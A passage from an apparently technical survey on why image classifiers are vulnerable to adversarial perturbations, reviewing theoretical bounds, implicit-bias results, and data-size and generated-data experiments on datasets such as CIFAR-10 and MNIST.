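The 92% bound applies only to the classifier that is perfect on clean images. A classifier that always answers 1 has a robust error of 50%. A theorem that Ding and colleagues state for Euclidean distance gives a bound for every classifier. If a set fills at least half the cube, all but a fraction e^(−πε²) of the cube lies within distance ε of it. Any classifier with two labels gives one of them to at least half the cube, so an attacker with a Euclidean budget of 1 can move all but 4.3% of the cube into the region with that label. If the two classes are equally common, the attacker can move nearly all images of the other class there, so every classifier has a robust error of at least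 45.7%. For comparison, two random noise images are about 22.6 apart.

However, these attacks can change the true label. When the attacker lowers the sum of the pixels below d/2, the correct label becomes 0, which is what the perfect classifier predicts. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, point out that such results depend on the definition of an adversarial example. A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples if we judge its predictions by the true label of the altered image, but it can have them if we keep the original label, as min-max training does. The noise example therefore shows the effect of a perturbation class that is too broad for the task, but doesn't explain why networks misclassify altered photographs that still look like pigs.

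### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, use a more realistic distribution. They assume that a generator g turns a list z of d independent standard normal numbers into an image, as many image-generating networks do. They also assume that g is smooth. In the simplest case, moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt, for some constant L. If a classifier assigns no more than half of the images to any one class, the share of images whose predicted class changes under some perturbation of norm at most η is at least

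1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this is 83%. Whether 2L is small relative to the images depends on d. If we scale the images so that their average norm matches that of z, their average norm is about √d. With L = 1, a perturbation of norm 2 is then 20% of the average image norm for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

Attacks also transfer between classifiers under the same assumptions. If two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of the images, the bound for perturbations that fool both is only 2δ lower. This would support blaming the data distribution if the assumptions hold for real images.

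Fawzi and colleagues calculated that, for a generator trained on CIFAR-10 with d = 100, changes of 10% of the average image norm must be enough to fool any classifier on at least a quarter of the images. In their tests, changes of 0.02% were enough for an ordinary wide network, which made it 500 times more fragile than the bound requires. Changes of 0.2% were enough for a network with min-max training, so even that network was 50 times more fragile than required. On photographs of house numbers, the bound was 36%, but the measured values for three ordinary networks were between 0.4% and 1.4%.

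The smoothness assumption may also be wrong. Fawzi and colleagues note that if people are robust to small perturbations, a smooth generator with very large d cannot describe natural images. The bound may not apply to a generator that uses a separate function for each class, because its images would jump from one class to another instead of changing gradually.

### Concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a task that does have a robust classifier. The task is to tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a data point lies on. A classifier that checks whether the norm exceeds 1.15 makes no errors and withstands any perturbation shorter than 0.15.

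But a classifier that makes even a few errors is vulnerable. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this bound is 0.10. Doubling it would require an error rate below two in a million.

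Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 50 million points from these spheres. It made no errors on 20 million test points, yet an attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. The distribution does allow robustness, since a simpler network can classify the spheres perfectly. When they started that network at a perfect solution and continued ordinary training, the average loss fell but the network became less robust, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors.

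The bound doesn't carry over to handwritten digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of the digit images, yet the average distance from an image to the set is 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but the average distance to its nearest error was only 1.3. The geometry of the data would therefore allow a classifier with the same error rate to keep its errors much further from the data. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), several teams have used this connection between error rate and distance to estimate how robust a classifier could be on a given dataset.

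### Classes that occupy tiny volumes

The bounds for cubes and spheres assume that the data spread out over the space. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier usually requires at least one class to have most of its mass in a very small volume, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call localization. If a classifier is right on most of a class even after any perturbation of norm ε, most of that class must lie at least ε inside the region where the classifier predicts it. In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its boundary, so for at least one class this inner part must have very little volume. For example, removing an outer layer of thickness 0.01 from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume.

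Localization is not sufficient for a robust classifier to exist, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues add a separation condition. Suppose each class has all but a share δ of its mass in some set, and at most a share γ of its mass within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ against perturbations of norm ε. This classifier predicts a class everywhere within ε of that class's set, with adjustments where these regions overlap.

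One of their examples is on a high-dimensional sphere. Half the data belong to a class whose distances from a pole are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere uniformly. A flat boundary at distance 0.1 separates the classes. An attacker with a budget of 0.01 can fool this classifier on about 10% of the class near the pole and almost none of the other, so the robust error is about 5%. Concentration bounds are uninformative here because the density near the pole has no upper limit. The theorem shows that a robust classifier exists, but not how to find it.

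To check whether real images are localized, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured three datasets: photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators. For each class, they computed the volume of a box around all its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. They then took minus the logarithm of this volume and divided it by the number of pixel values to get λ. For the seeds, the average λ was 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. Even the lower figure means that a class fits into about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the volume of the cube of all possible images.

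This makes a concentration bound by Shafahi and colleagues useless for these images. At λ = 0.80, the bound guarantees nothing until the attacker can change pixels by about 0.5 on average, which is enough to turn any picture grey.

The volumes are rough estimates. The method needs more images per class than each image has pixel values, so the team made at least 30,000 per class by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering seed photographs. Altered copies of 300 seed photographs may fill less space than 30,000 separate photographs would. Much of the localization is also common to all classes, since λ for the whole seed dataset was already 0.43 at 32 × 32 pixels. The team did not measure whether the classes are separated and considers doing so generally intractable for real images.

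They also found that attacks needed smaller changes per pixel at higher resolution, even though localization increased. They tested 16 combinations of network and defence at each resolution and kept the most robust. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed for a 90% success rate fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and 23 for generated pictures. But the larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total size of the perturbation, measured by its Euclidean norm, rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the networks cause the trend.

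### Computing the lowest possible robust error

For a finite set of images from two classes, we can compute the lowest robust error exactly. If two images from different classes are within 2κ of each other, an attacker with budget κ can turn both into the same image, so no classifier can get both right. We form as many such pairs as possible, using each image at most once, and each pair forces at least one error. With 2,000 images per class, 600 pairs would mean at least 600 errors in 4,000, or 15%. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proves that some classifier attains this minimum, in line with the minimax theorems described earlier.

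They applied the method to two classes from each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images). Under the max norm, they found the classes "very well separated", so the lower bounds were of little interest. Under the Euclidean norm, networks with min-max training did worse than the computed minimum, and the gap grew with the budget, especially on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, min-max training stopped converging at budgets above 1.5, although the best possible classifier is reduced to guessing only at a much larger budget.

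Pydi and Jog made similar calculations for four datasets, with up to 5,000 images per class. In *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) extended the method to many classes. They kept the computation manageable by ignoring interactions that involve many classes at once.

A computed minimum of zero is weak evidence that a robust classifier exists, because samples in high dimensions are far apart for almost any distribution. If we drew 2,000 images per class from the noise distribution above, hardly any two would be closer than 21, so the computed minimum would be zero for every budget up to about 10. Yet no classifier is robust on that distribution even against a budget of 1. Pydi and Jog also warn that the true minimum may be above zero even when the minimum computed from a sample is zero. They therefore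 repeated the calculation with a small cloud of normally distributed points around each image.

### Altering images without changing their meaning

Ding and colleagues tested directly how much robustness depends on the distribution of the images. They blurred the strokes of MNIST digits and increased the contrast of CIFAR-10 photographs, a process they call saturation. At saturation level p, a pixel value x becomes

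1/2 + sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)/2.

Level 2 leaves the image unchanged, and higher levels push pixels towards 0 or 1, though people can still recognize the objects. New networks were trained and tested on each version separately, with a max-norm budget of 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for photographs.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, clean | Min-max training, clean | Min-max training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
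| MNIST, rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, most blurred | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, level 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rounded to 0 or 1 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

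Between the original photographs and level 16, accuracy after ordinary training fell by only 2.1 points, but accuracy under attack after min-max training rose by 36.2 points.

A simple classifier explains the high scores at the strongest saturation levels. From level 8 upwards, every pixel is at least 0.125 from 0.5, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can't push any pixel across 0.5. The classifier can therefore remove the perturbation by rounding each pixel to 0 or 1, and then apply the ordinary network trained on rounded images. Its robust accuracy is 80.3% against every attack within this budget, about the same as that of the min-max networks. This doesn't work on the original photographs, because the attacker can flip pixels that are close to 0.5.

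Ding and colleagues considered two other explanations. Saturated pixels are near the edge of the allowed range, which leaves the attacker less room, but letting attacks go outside that range barely changed the results. Saturation also increases the distance between classes, but distance alone doesn't determine robustness. Robust accuracy was 90.3%, 95.5% and 98.6% on three versions of MNIST with the same average distance between classes.

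Saturation at any finite level is reversible, so it removes no information and leaves the lowest possible clean error unchanged. Changing the images under a fixed budget is therefore equivalent to keeping the images and changing the perturbation class. The experiment shows that robustness depends on the combination of images and perturbation class. It doesn't establish the best possible robust accuracy on any version of the images, beyond what rounding guarantees.

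### What better training data cannot change

As in the example with 101 features, better training data can reduce the robust error only to the limit set by the test distribution and the perturbation class. Słowik and Bottou's theorem can still apply when that limit is high, but the dataset it guarantees may be useless. In the noise example with a Euclidean budget of 1, the attacker can mix the classes so thoroughly that no classifier has an error below 45.7% on the attacked data, so a model trained on that data could do little better than guess.

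We can lower the limit only by changing the test images or what the attacker may do to them. A camera that recorded only black and white pixels would protect against small changes made after recording, but it would reduce clean accuracy. Adding black and white images to the training set would not protect a classifier that still has to handle ordinary photographs.

For photographs, the accuracy of robust networks under attack gives an upper bound on the unavoidable error. The best ImageNet model mentioned earlier had 62.3% accuracy under attack at 4/255, so the unavoidable error at that perturbation size is at most 37.7%, unless a stronger attack lowers the model's accuracy. Min-max training makes networks far more robust on the same photographs, so much of an ordinary network's vulnerability is avoidable without changing the test distribution.

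## Robust classifiers that ordinary training misses

If much of a network's vulnerability is avoidable, we need to test the diagnosis claim directly, using data on which a robust classifier is known to exist and drawing the training and test examples from the same distribution. If ordinary training still produces a vulnerable network, we can't blame a mismatch between the training data and the task.

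### Faces and digits with a known best classifier

Nobody knows the best possible classifier for real photographs. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, therefore built image datasets from a model whose probabilities they could compute. They fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the images of each class, with each component concentrated near a flat, low-dimensional piece of pixel space, and sampled new images from these mixtures. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error on clean images, picks the class under which an image is more probable. They made 12 datasets of faces (smiling or not smiling, for example) and three of handwritten digits. The samples are slightly blurry but realistic, and the optimal classifier is almost always right.

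Whether this classifier is robust depends on a symmetry condition. Suppose every component has the same small amount of noise around its flat piece and the same spread within it. As the noise shrinks, the optimal classifier assigns an image to the nearest piece. Moving an image by some distance changes its distance to any piece by at most that much, so no perturbation smaller than half the gap between the classes can fool the classifier, regardless of the number of pixels.

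Without symmetry, the optimal classifier can be fragile. Suppose classes A and B are both normal with mean 0, but A has standard deviation 0.01 and B has standard deviation 1. The best rule predicts A between about −0.03 and 0.03 and is right 98.7% of the time. But every correctly classified point of class A is within about 0.03 of the boundary. If both classes had standard deviation 0.01 and their means were 0 and 1, the boundary would be at 0.5, far from nearly all the data.

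Richardson and Weiss made a symmetric and an asymmetric version of each dataset. For male and female faces, the average Euclidean change needed to fool the optimal classifier was 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric one. People can hardly see changes below 1.5 on these images, while changes of about 3 are obvious.

They then trained ordinary classifiers on the symmetric versions. The convolutional networks were accurate but vulnerable on all 15 datasets. The robustness of support vector machines (SVMs), which look for the boundary with the largest margin, depended on the kernel. A linear SVM was vulnerable, but an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares a new image with training images by Euclidean distance, was much more robust. The table shows the results for smiling and non-smiling faces.

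| Classifier | Average change needed to fool it |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 3.14 |
| RBF SVM | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear SVM | 0.58 |

The network did not become more robust when it was wider or deeper, trained for longer, or trained on more data, up to a million freshly sampled images. Min-max training produced a robust network at only one of the settings tried, and that network was much less accurate than the RBF SVM.

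This is strong evidence against the diagnosis claim for these 15 distributions, because another method found a robust classifier from the same examples. The figure for the RBF SVM is only an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed with smaller changes, but a theorem also supports the optimal classifier's robustness. It is less clear how far the result applies to photographs, because real images may be asymmetric. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the RBF SVM was again more robust than the network, but its clean accuracy was 7% lower on average.

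### A large margin with little robustness

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that ordinary training can fail to find a robust network even when one exists, and their proof gives a reason. Their training set consists of points in d dimensions, each of length √d and nearly perpendicular to all the others, with a substantial fraction of the points in each class. The model is a two-layer ReLU network, which is a sum of terms of the form v·ReLU(⟨w, x⟩ + b).

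A robust network for this data has one neuron per example. Each neuron has a negative bias, so it switches on only when the input is close to its own example. A perturbation must be at least a fixed fraction of √d long to switch that neuron off or another one on. Since any two inputs are at most 2√d apart, no network could be more robust by more than a constant factor.

Gradient descent goes elsewhere because of its implicit bias. With logistic or exponential loss, the weights keep growing once the network classifies every training example correctly. Earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky shows where their direction ends up when the steps are infinitesimally small. It converges to a point that satisfies the KKT conditions for this problem:

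minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where θ contains all the weights and biases and N is the network. In a linear model, small weights with a score of at least 1 mean that the boundary is far from the data. In a ReLU network this link breaks, because the large biases that make the network robust add to the norm.

In an example from Vardi and colleagues, the training points lie on the coordinate axes, one per axis, with half in each class. The table compares three networks that give every training point a score of exactly 1 or −1, for d = 3,072. The norms are the smallest that can be reached by rescaling the layers without changing the network's output.

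| Network | ‖θ‖² | Smallest change that brings a score to zero |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example, with biases | 6,148 | 27.7 |
| One neuron per example, no biases | 111 | 1.4 |
| One neuron per class, no biases | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The robust network has by far the largest norm. In the other two, each training point lies exactly on the edge of the region where the neurons of the opposite class switch on. When an attacker moves slightly along all 1,536 axes of the opposite class, each axis contributes a small amount, and these amounts add up.

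The theorem applies to every point satisfying the KKT conditions, whatever the network's width or starting weights. With m training examples, a perturbation of length √(d/m), up to a constant factor, changes the predicted class of every one of them. Its direction is the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones, so the same perturbation works on every network that training might reach. Attacks would therefore transfer between these networks, even though a robust network exists for the same data.

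The theorem covers only attacks on training points, and it requires fewer training points than dimensions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions by replacing the single points with clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. Networks that reach a small enough training loss then classify new examples well, but a small perturbation in one fixed direction still fools them, however many training examples are drawn from the same distribution.

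The direction in which the weights grow depends on the training objective. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) shows that, for linear models under max-norm attacks, gradient descent on the worst-case logistic loss tends towards the classifier with the largest robust margin.

### Learning the average of a class

The last row of the table describes a network in which one neuron responds to everything in its class. Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that training on clustered data leads to this kind of network. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved it for a similar setting in *Feature Averaging*.

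The data have k clusters with perpendicular centres of length √d and normally distributed noise. Each of the two classes contains several clusters, as a class "animal" might contain cats, dogs and frogs. After training, the weights of every positive neuron are close to a multiple of the average positive centre, and those of every negative neuron are close to a multiple of the average negative centre. This network is almost always right on clean data, but perturbations of length about √(d/k) fool it. A network that recognizes each cluster separately withstands perturbations of order √d.

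With k = 10 clusters in d = 3,072 dimensions, the averaging network fails at a distance of 17.5 from a cluster centre. A classifier that picks the nearest centre fails at 39.2, 2.2 times as far. With 1,000 clusters, the ratio would be 22. Feature averaging therefore explains a large loss of robustness only when each class contains many separate features.

The proof assumes very small starting weights, a tiny learning rate and, for k clusters, at least on the order of k¹⁰ dimensions and k⁷ examples. For ten clusters, k¹⁰ is ten billion. These conditions seem stronger than necessary, since a simulation with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples also produced averaged weights.

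### Finer labels

In this model, more detailed labels improve robustness. Li and colleagues kept the same inputs but labelled each one with its cluster instead of its class. They proved that gradient descent on a network with k outputs then aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre. Adding up the predicted probabilities for the clusters in each class gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d, which is the best possible up to a constant.

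When training uses only two labels, every positive cluster pulls a positive neuron in its own direction, and nothing in the loss separates the clusters. Training on cluster labels adds a penalty when a neuron for the "cat" cluster responds to dogs.

Fitting the finer labels doesn't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues describe another network in which each neuron's weights are its own cluster centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. It fits the cluster labels almost perfectly, yet perturbations of length about √(d/k) make it misclassify inputs. The finer labels help because gradient descent, starting from small weights, is biased towards the robust solution over this one.

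Li and colleagues also tested finer labels on real images with ResNet-18 networks. For CIFAR-10 the task was to tell the first five classes from the last five, and for MNIST to tell odd digits from even ones. They trained one network with two labels and another with all ten, then tested both on the two-way task. The networks trained with ten labels were more robust on both datasets, and on synthetic clusters as well. They measured robustness with standard gradient attacks, which can overstate it, as the optimized datasets showed earlier. Ten labels also don't eliminate the vulnerability, because the vulnerable CIFAR-10 networks described earlier already use them. Li and colleagues cite other work in which labels for the parts of an object improved robustness, so even finer labels might help more.

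A dataset with cluster labels is not a P_mix, because the labels have changed. The experiment also changes the network's output layer. It still supports a broader version of the training claim, in which the "right data" may include extra information about each example.

### Changing the network instead of the data

We can also keep the two-class labels and change the activation function. Min and Vidal proposed a polynomial ReLU, which multiplies a neuron's response by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. A neuron that points at the average of many clusters then responds weakly to all of them, so pointing at a single cluster works better.

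In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) later proved that this works. They rescale the data so that the cluster centres have length 1. No classifier can then reliably withstand perturbations of length √2/2, or about 0.71, because that is half the distance between two centres. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which in effect picks the nearest centre, comes arbitrarily close to this limit in high dimensions. A polynomial ReLU network trained with squared loss and no adversarial examples does too, when the clusters are tight. In a test with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, an ordinary ReLU network fell well short of the limit. Making it four layers deep, switching to tanh or using logistic regression did not fix this.

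The theorem assumes that the starting weights are not nearly equidistant from two centres. Random weights in high dimensions don't satisfy this assumption, but they still worked in experiments. They have to be small, because large starting weights leave the network vulnerable.

### Many weak features or a few strong ones

Features can also differ in strength. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) models an image as a set of patches. A few patches contain a strong feature of the class, such as a cat's ears. The rest contain a weak one, such as the texture of its fur, mixed with noise. The attacker's budget is about the size of a weak feature, so an attack can replace a weak feature with another class's but can barely change a strong one.

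A network can bring the training loss close to zero using only the strong features or only the weak ones. Ordinary training favours the weak ones because there are so many of them. Early in training, the weight on a feature grows in proportion to the sum of its cubed strengths over all the patches, other things being equal. In one simulation, the strong feature appeared in one patch with strength 2 and the weak feature in 15 patches with strength 1, so the sums were 8 and 15, and the network learned the weak feature first. Once that feature is enough to classify the training images, the gradient almost vanishes and the strong feature's weight hardly grows. Li and Li prove that the trained network is accurate on clean images and wrong on nearly all attacked ones.

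Min-max training begins the same way. Once the weak feature's weight is large enough, the attack starts to cancel that feature, so its weight stops growing while the strong feature's weight catches up. Li and Li found a similar pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers, using images built by the method of Ilyas and colleagues.

Li and Li also state that the network from min-max training is robust to every allowed perturbation. But the network adds up its responses over all patches, so an attacker can fool it by planting a little of another class's strong feature in each one. With the simulation's budget of 1.2 and 16 patches, the planted features add up to 19.2, compared with 2 for the true class. The same attack works under the theorem's general assumptions, because there are so many weak features and the budget is about as large as one of them. The attack used in training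 does not search for such changes, since it only lowers the score of the correct class.

A robust classifier exists when the strong features are much larger than the budget. It classifies by the single strongest patch instead of the sum of all patches. Ordinary training therefore misses a robust classifier on this distribution too, but the analysis does not show that min-max training finds one.

### Slow convergence and flat minima

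Even when ordinary training converges to the most robust solution, it may take too long to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a ReLU network with two neurons and two training points, −1 and 1, from opposite classes. The most robust decision threshold is 0. Gradient descent converges to it, but for almost all starting weights the threshold's distance from 0 after t steps shrinks only like 1/ln t. This is because the threshold equals a quantity that converges to a constant, divided by weights that grow like ln t. If the threshold is off by 0.1 after a thousand steps, it will be off by about 0.05 after a million and 0.025 after a trillion.

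Many different networks fit the same data, and flatness might help us pick out the robust ones. A minimum is flat if the loss changes little when the weights change. In a linear model, changing the input has the same effect on the score as a suitable change to the weights, which suggests that a flat minimum should also resist changes to the input. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) works out how far this holds for deep networks.

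They measure the sharpness of the last layer at an example as

‖w‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σ p_j(1 − p_j),

where w contains the last layer's weights, φ is the layer's input and p_j is the predicted probability of class j. They prove that a small perturbation raises the loss by at most a term proportional to the sharpness plus a term that does not depend on it. Flatness therefore guarantees robustness close to the example, but even at zero sharpness the guaranteed radius stays finite.

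The last factor measures uncertainty. With two classes, it is 0.5 when the network gives each a probability of 50% and about 0.02 when it gives one 99%. Confident predictions are flat whether or not they are correct. When Walter and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, sharpness rose to a peak near the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero, because the attacked images ended up in wide, flat regions where the network was confidently wrong.

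They also changed the flatness directly by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. With larger factors, the loss stayed flat for longer along the path of an attack and then rose suddenly. Scaling all the class scores by the same factor doesn't change which one is highest, so the predictions on both clean and attacked images stay the same. A network can therefore become much flatter without any change in its robust accuracy.

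### Could another dataset steer the same algorithm?

A defender of the data explanation can reply that these results concern particular datasets, and that different data might have led the same algorithm to a robust network. This is correct as far as it goes. Vardi, Frei and their colleagues prove that an algorithm fails on certain distributions. Refuting the training claim would require proving that it fails on every distribution, which none of this work tries to do. The finer labels are one case where changing the data does lead the same algorithm to a robust network.

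The perpendicular points of Vardi and colleagues show how hard it is to get from one statement to the other. If we shift copies of the training points by the perturbation that fools the network and add them with their original labels, any network that fits the larger dataset resists that perturbation at those points. The new network may have a different weakness, but the theorem no longer applies, because the copies are nearly parallel to the originals rather than perpendicular. Covering every allowed position would guarantee robustness but, as before, would take far too many points. Whether a dataset of practical size would be enough is an open question.

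The reply gives less support to the diagnosis claim. If we blame the data whenever a different dataset would have prevented the vulnerability, we should also blame the network whenever a different network would have. On clustered data, either change works. On the symmetric faces, replacing the convolutional network with an RBF SVM made the classifier much more robust, while training the network on a million images did not help. In these cases, the data and the learning method jointly cause the vulnerability.

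The two remedies also require different knowledge. Someone has to know each example's cluster to write the finer labels, but the polynomial ReLU network learned the clusters from the two-class labels.

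## More data and generated data in adversarial training

Min-max training can produce a network that resists attacks on its training images but not on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained such a network on CIFAR-10. It fitted the attacked training images completely and had 87% accuracy on clean test images, but only 47% on attacked test images. The usual remedy for such a gap between training and test performance is more examples from the same distribution. In min-max training, the amount of data may therefore matter as much as the distribution it comes from.

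### Why an attacker raises the number of examples needed

Schmidt and colleagues study two classes with normally distributed examples centered at θ and −θ, where θ is a d-dimensional vector of length √d. The noise in each feature has standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label, 1 or −1, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier. It needs only one example for 99% clean accuracy, but for 99% robust accuracy against changes of up to κ per feature, it needs on the order of κ²√d examples, unless κ is very small.

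Suppose there are a million features, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 20. The table shows the approximate accuracy of this learner.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at κ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 100% | 82% |
| 30 | 100% | 99.9% |

With one training example, each weight is almost entirely noise. The errors in a million weights mostly cancel on a clean input but add up under attack. Averaging over more examples makes these errors smaller.

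In this model, ordinary training without attacks makes the learner robust once there is enough data from the original distribution. This works because the attacker's budget is smaller than every feature's mean, unlike in the earlier example with 101 features.

Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no other learner can do much better. They draw the entries of θ at random from a standard normal distribution and give the learner at most about κ²√d/log d examples. Every learning algorithm then has an average robust error close to 50%. Given the training data, a new positive example is normally distributed around some point z, and a new negative one around −z. With so few examples, every entry of z is usually smaller than κ, so the attacker can subtract z from positive examples and add it to negative ones. The training data then no longer helps to tell the classes apart. The same two perturbations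 work against every algorithm, so attacks transfer between learners that have only their training data in common.

The model doesn't predict how much data photographs require. With 3,072 features, as in a CIFAR-10 image, and σ = 4.7, the simple learner needs one example for 99% clean accuracy and about five for 99% robust accuracy.

### The exception for nearly black and white images

In a second model, each feature is 1 or −1 and matches its class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to 1 or −1 removes every change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough for both clean and robust accuracy.

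MNIST digits resemble this model because most of their pixels are almost fully black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues added a thresholding layer to their networks, they needed far fewer digits to train robust ones. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. This agrees with Ding and colleagues' saturation experiment, where rounding protected high-contrast photographs but not the originals.

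They also trained networks on subsets of a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. As the subsets grew, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

### A task that needs exponentially more data

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a task with a much larger gap. Each input has many large features, which are 1 or −1 at random, and one tiny feature. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always equals the label. A classifier that uses only the tiny feature is always right on clean data, but the attacker can erase that feature. A robust classifier exists, since the large features determine the label. But the rule has no pattern, so a learner can't infer the label of a combination it hasn't seen.

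With 50,000 training examples, 23 features are enough to keep any learner's average robust accuracy below 51%. The 22 large features have about 4.2 million combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. Bubeck and colleagues listed this kind of data shortage as one possible reason for adversarial vulnerability.

To see whether CIFAR-10 has similar features, Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 directions, ordered by how much the images vary along each one. The last 2,560 directions contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network given only these directions reached 85% test accuracy. The images vary too little along these directions for a robust classifier to rely on them.

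They measured robustness by certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a proof rules out every attack within the budget. Such proofs are easy for their robust networks, because the output can change by at most the distance the image moves. On subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the dataset added about 5 points of certified accuracy against changes of Euclidean norm 36/255, with the total amount of training held constant. Longer training on the same images helped much less. The networks were large enough to fit the training images robustly, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain their errors on the test set.

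### When more data widens the gap

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) seems to point the other way. It studies how much higher a robust model's loss is than an ordinary model's on clean test data. The classifiers are linear, with a limit on the size of each weight, and the loss is minus the score for the correct label.

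This example has one feature, with mean 1 for the positive class, −1 for the negative class, and standard deviation 2. The weight can range from −1 to 1. Ordinary training multiplies each feature value by its label, averages the results over the training data, and sets the weight to 1 if the average is positive or −1 if it is negative. Min-max training does the same, except that it sets the weight to zero when the average is within κ of zero. The table shows the average difference in clean test loss.

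| Training examples | Gap at κ = 0.5 | Gap at κ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

At κ = 1.5 the attacker can reverse the feature, so a robust model should ignore it, and min-max training does so more reliably with more data. At κ = 0.5 the feature is worth using. As the amount of data increases, the gap between the ordinary and robust models first grows, because the ordinary model learns the correct sign more often while the robust model still often ignores the feature. The gap then shrinks as both models converge to the same weight.

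Chen and colleagues prove that the gap always grows if κ exceeds every feature's mean. If κ is below all the means, the gap grows at first but eventually shrinks to zero. The growth can last arbitrarily long when κ is close to a mean. In simulations of linear regression with normally distributed inputs and up to 20 examples, the gap kept growing even at κ = 0.05.

This doesn't contradict Schmidt and colleagues, because the gap is in clean loss, and a robust model can become more robust while that gap widens. In practice, the gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 has narrowed as researchers have added data.

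### From unlabelled photographs to generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled photographs to min-max training. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues used images generated by a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. Wang and colleagues switched to a better diffusion model in 2023. The current record is from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

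The table gives results from the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues at a max-norm budget of 8/255. The numbers after "WRN", a type of image classifier, give the network's depth and width. Every network except the first had min-max training.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | WRN-28-10 | None (ordinary training) | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2019 | WRN-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
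| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
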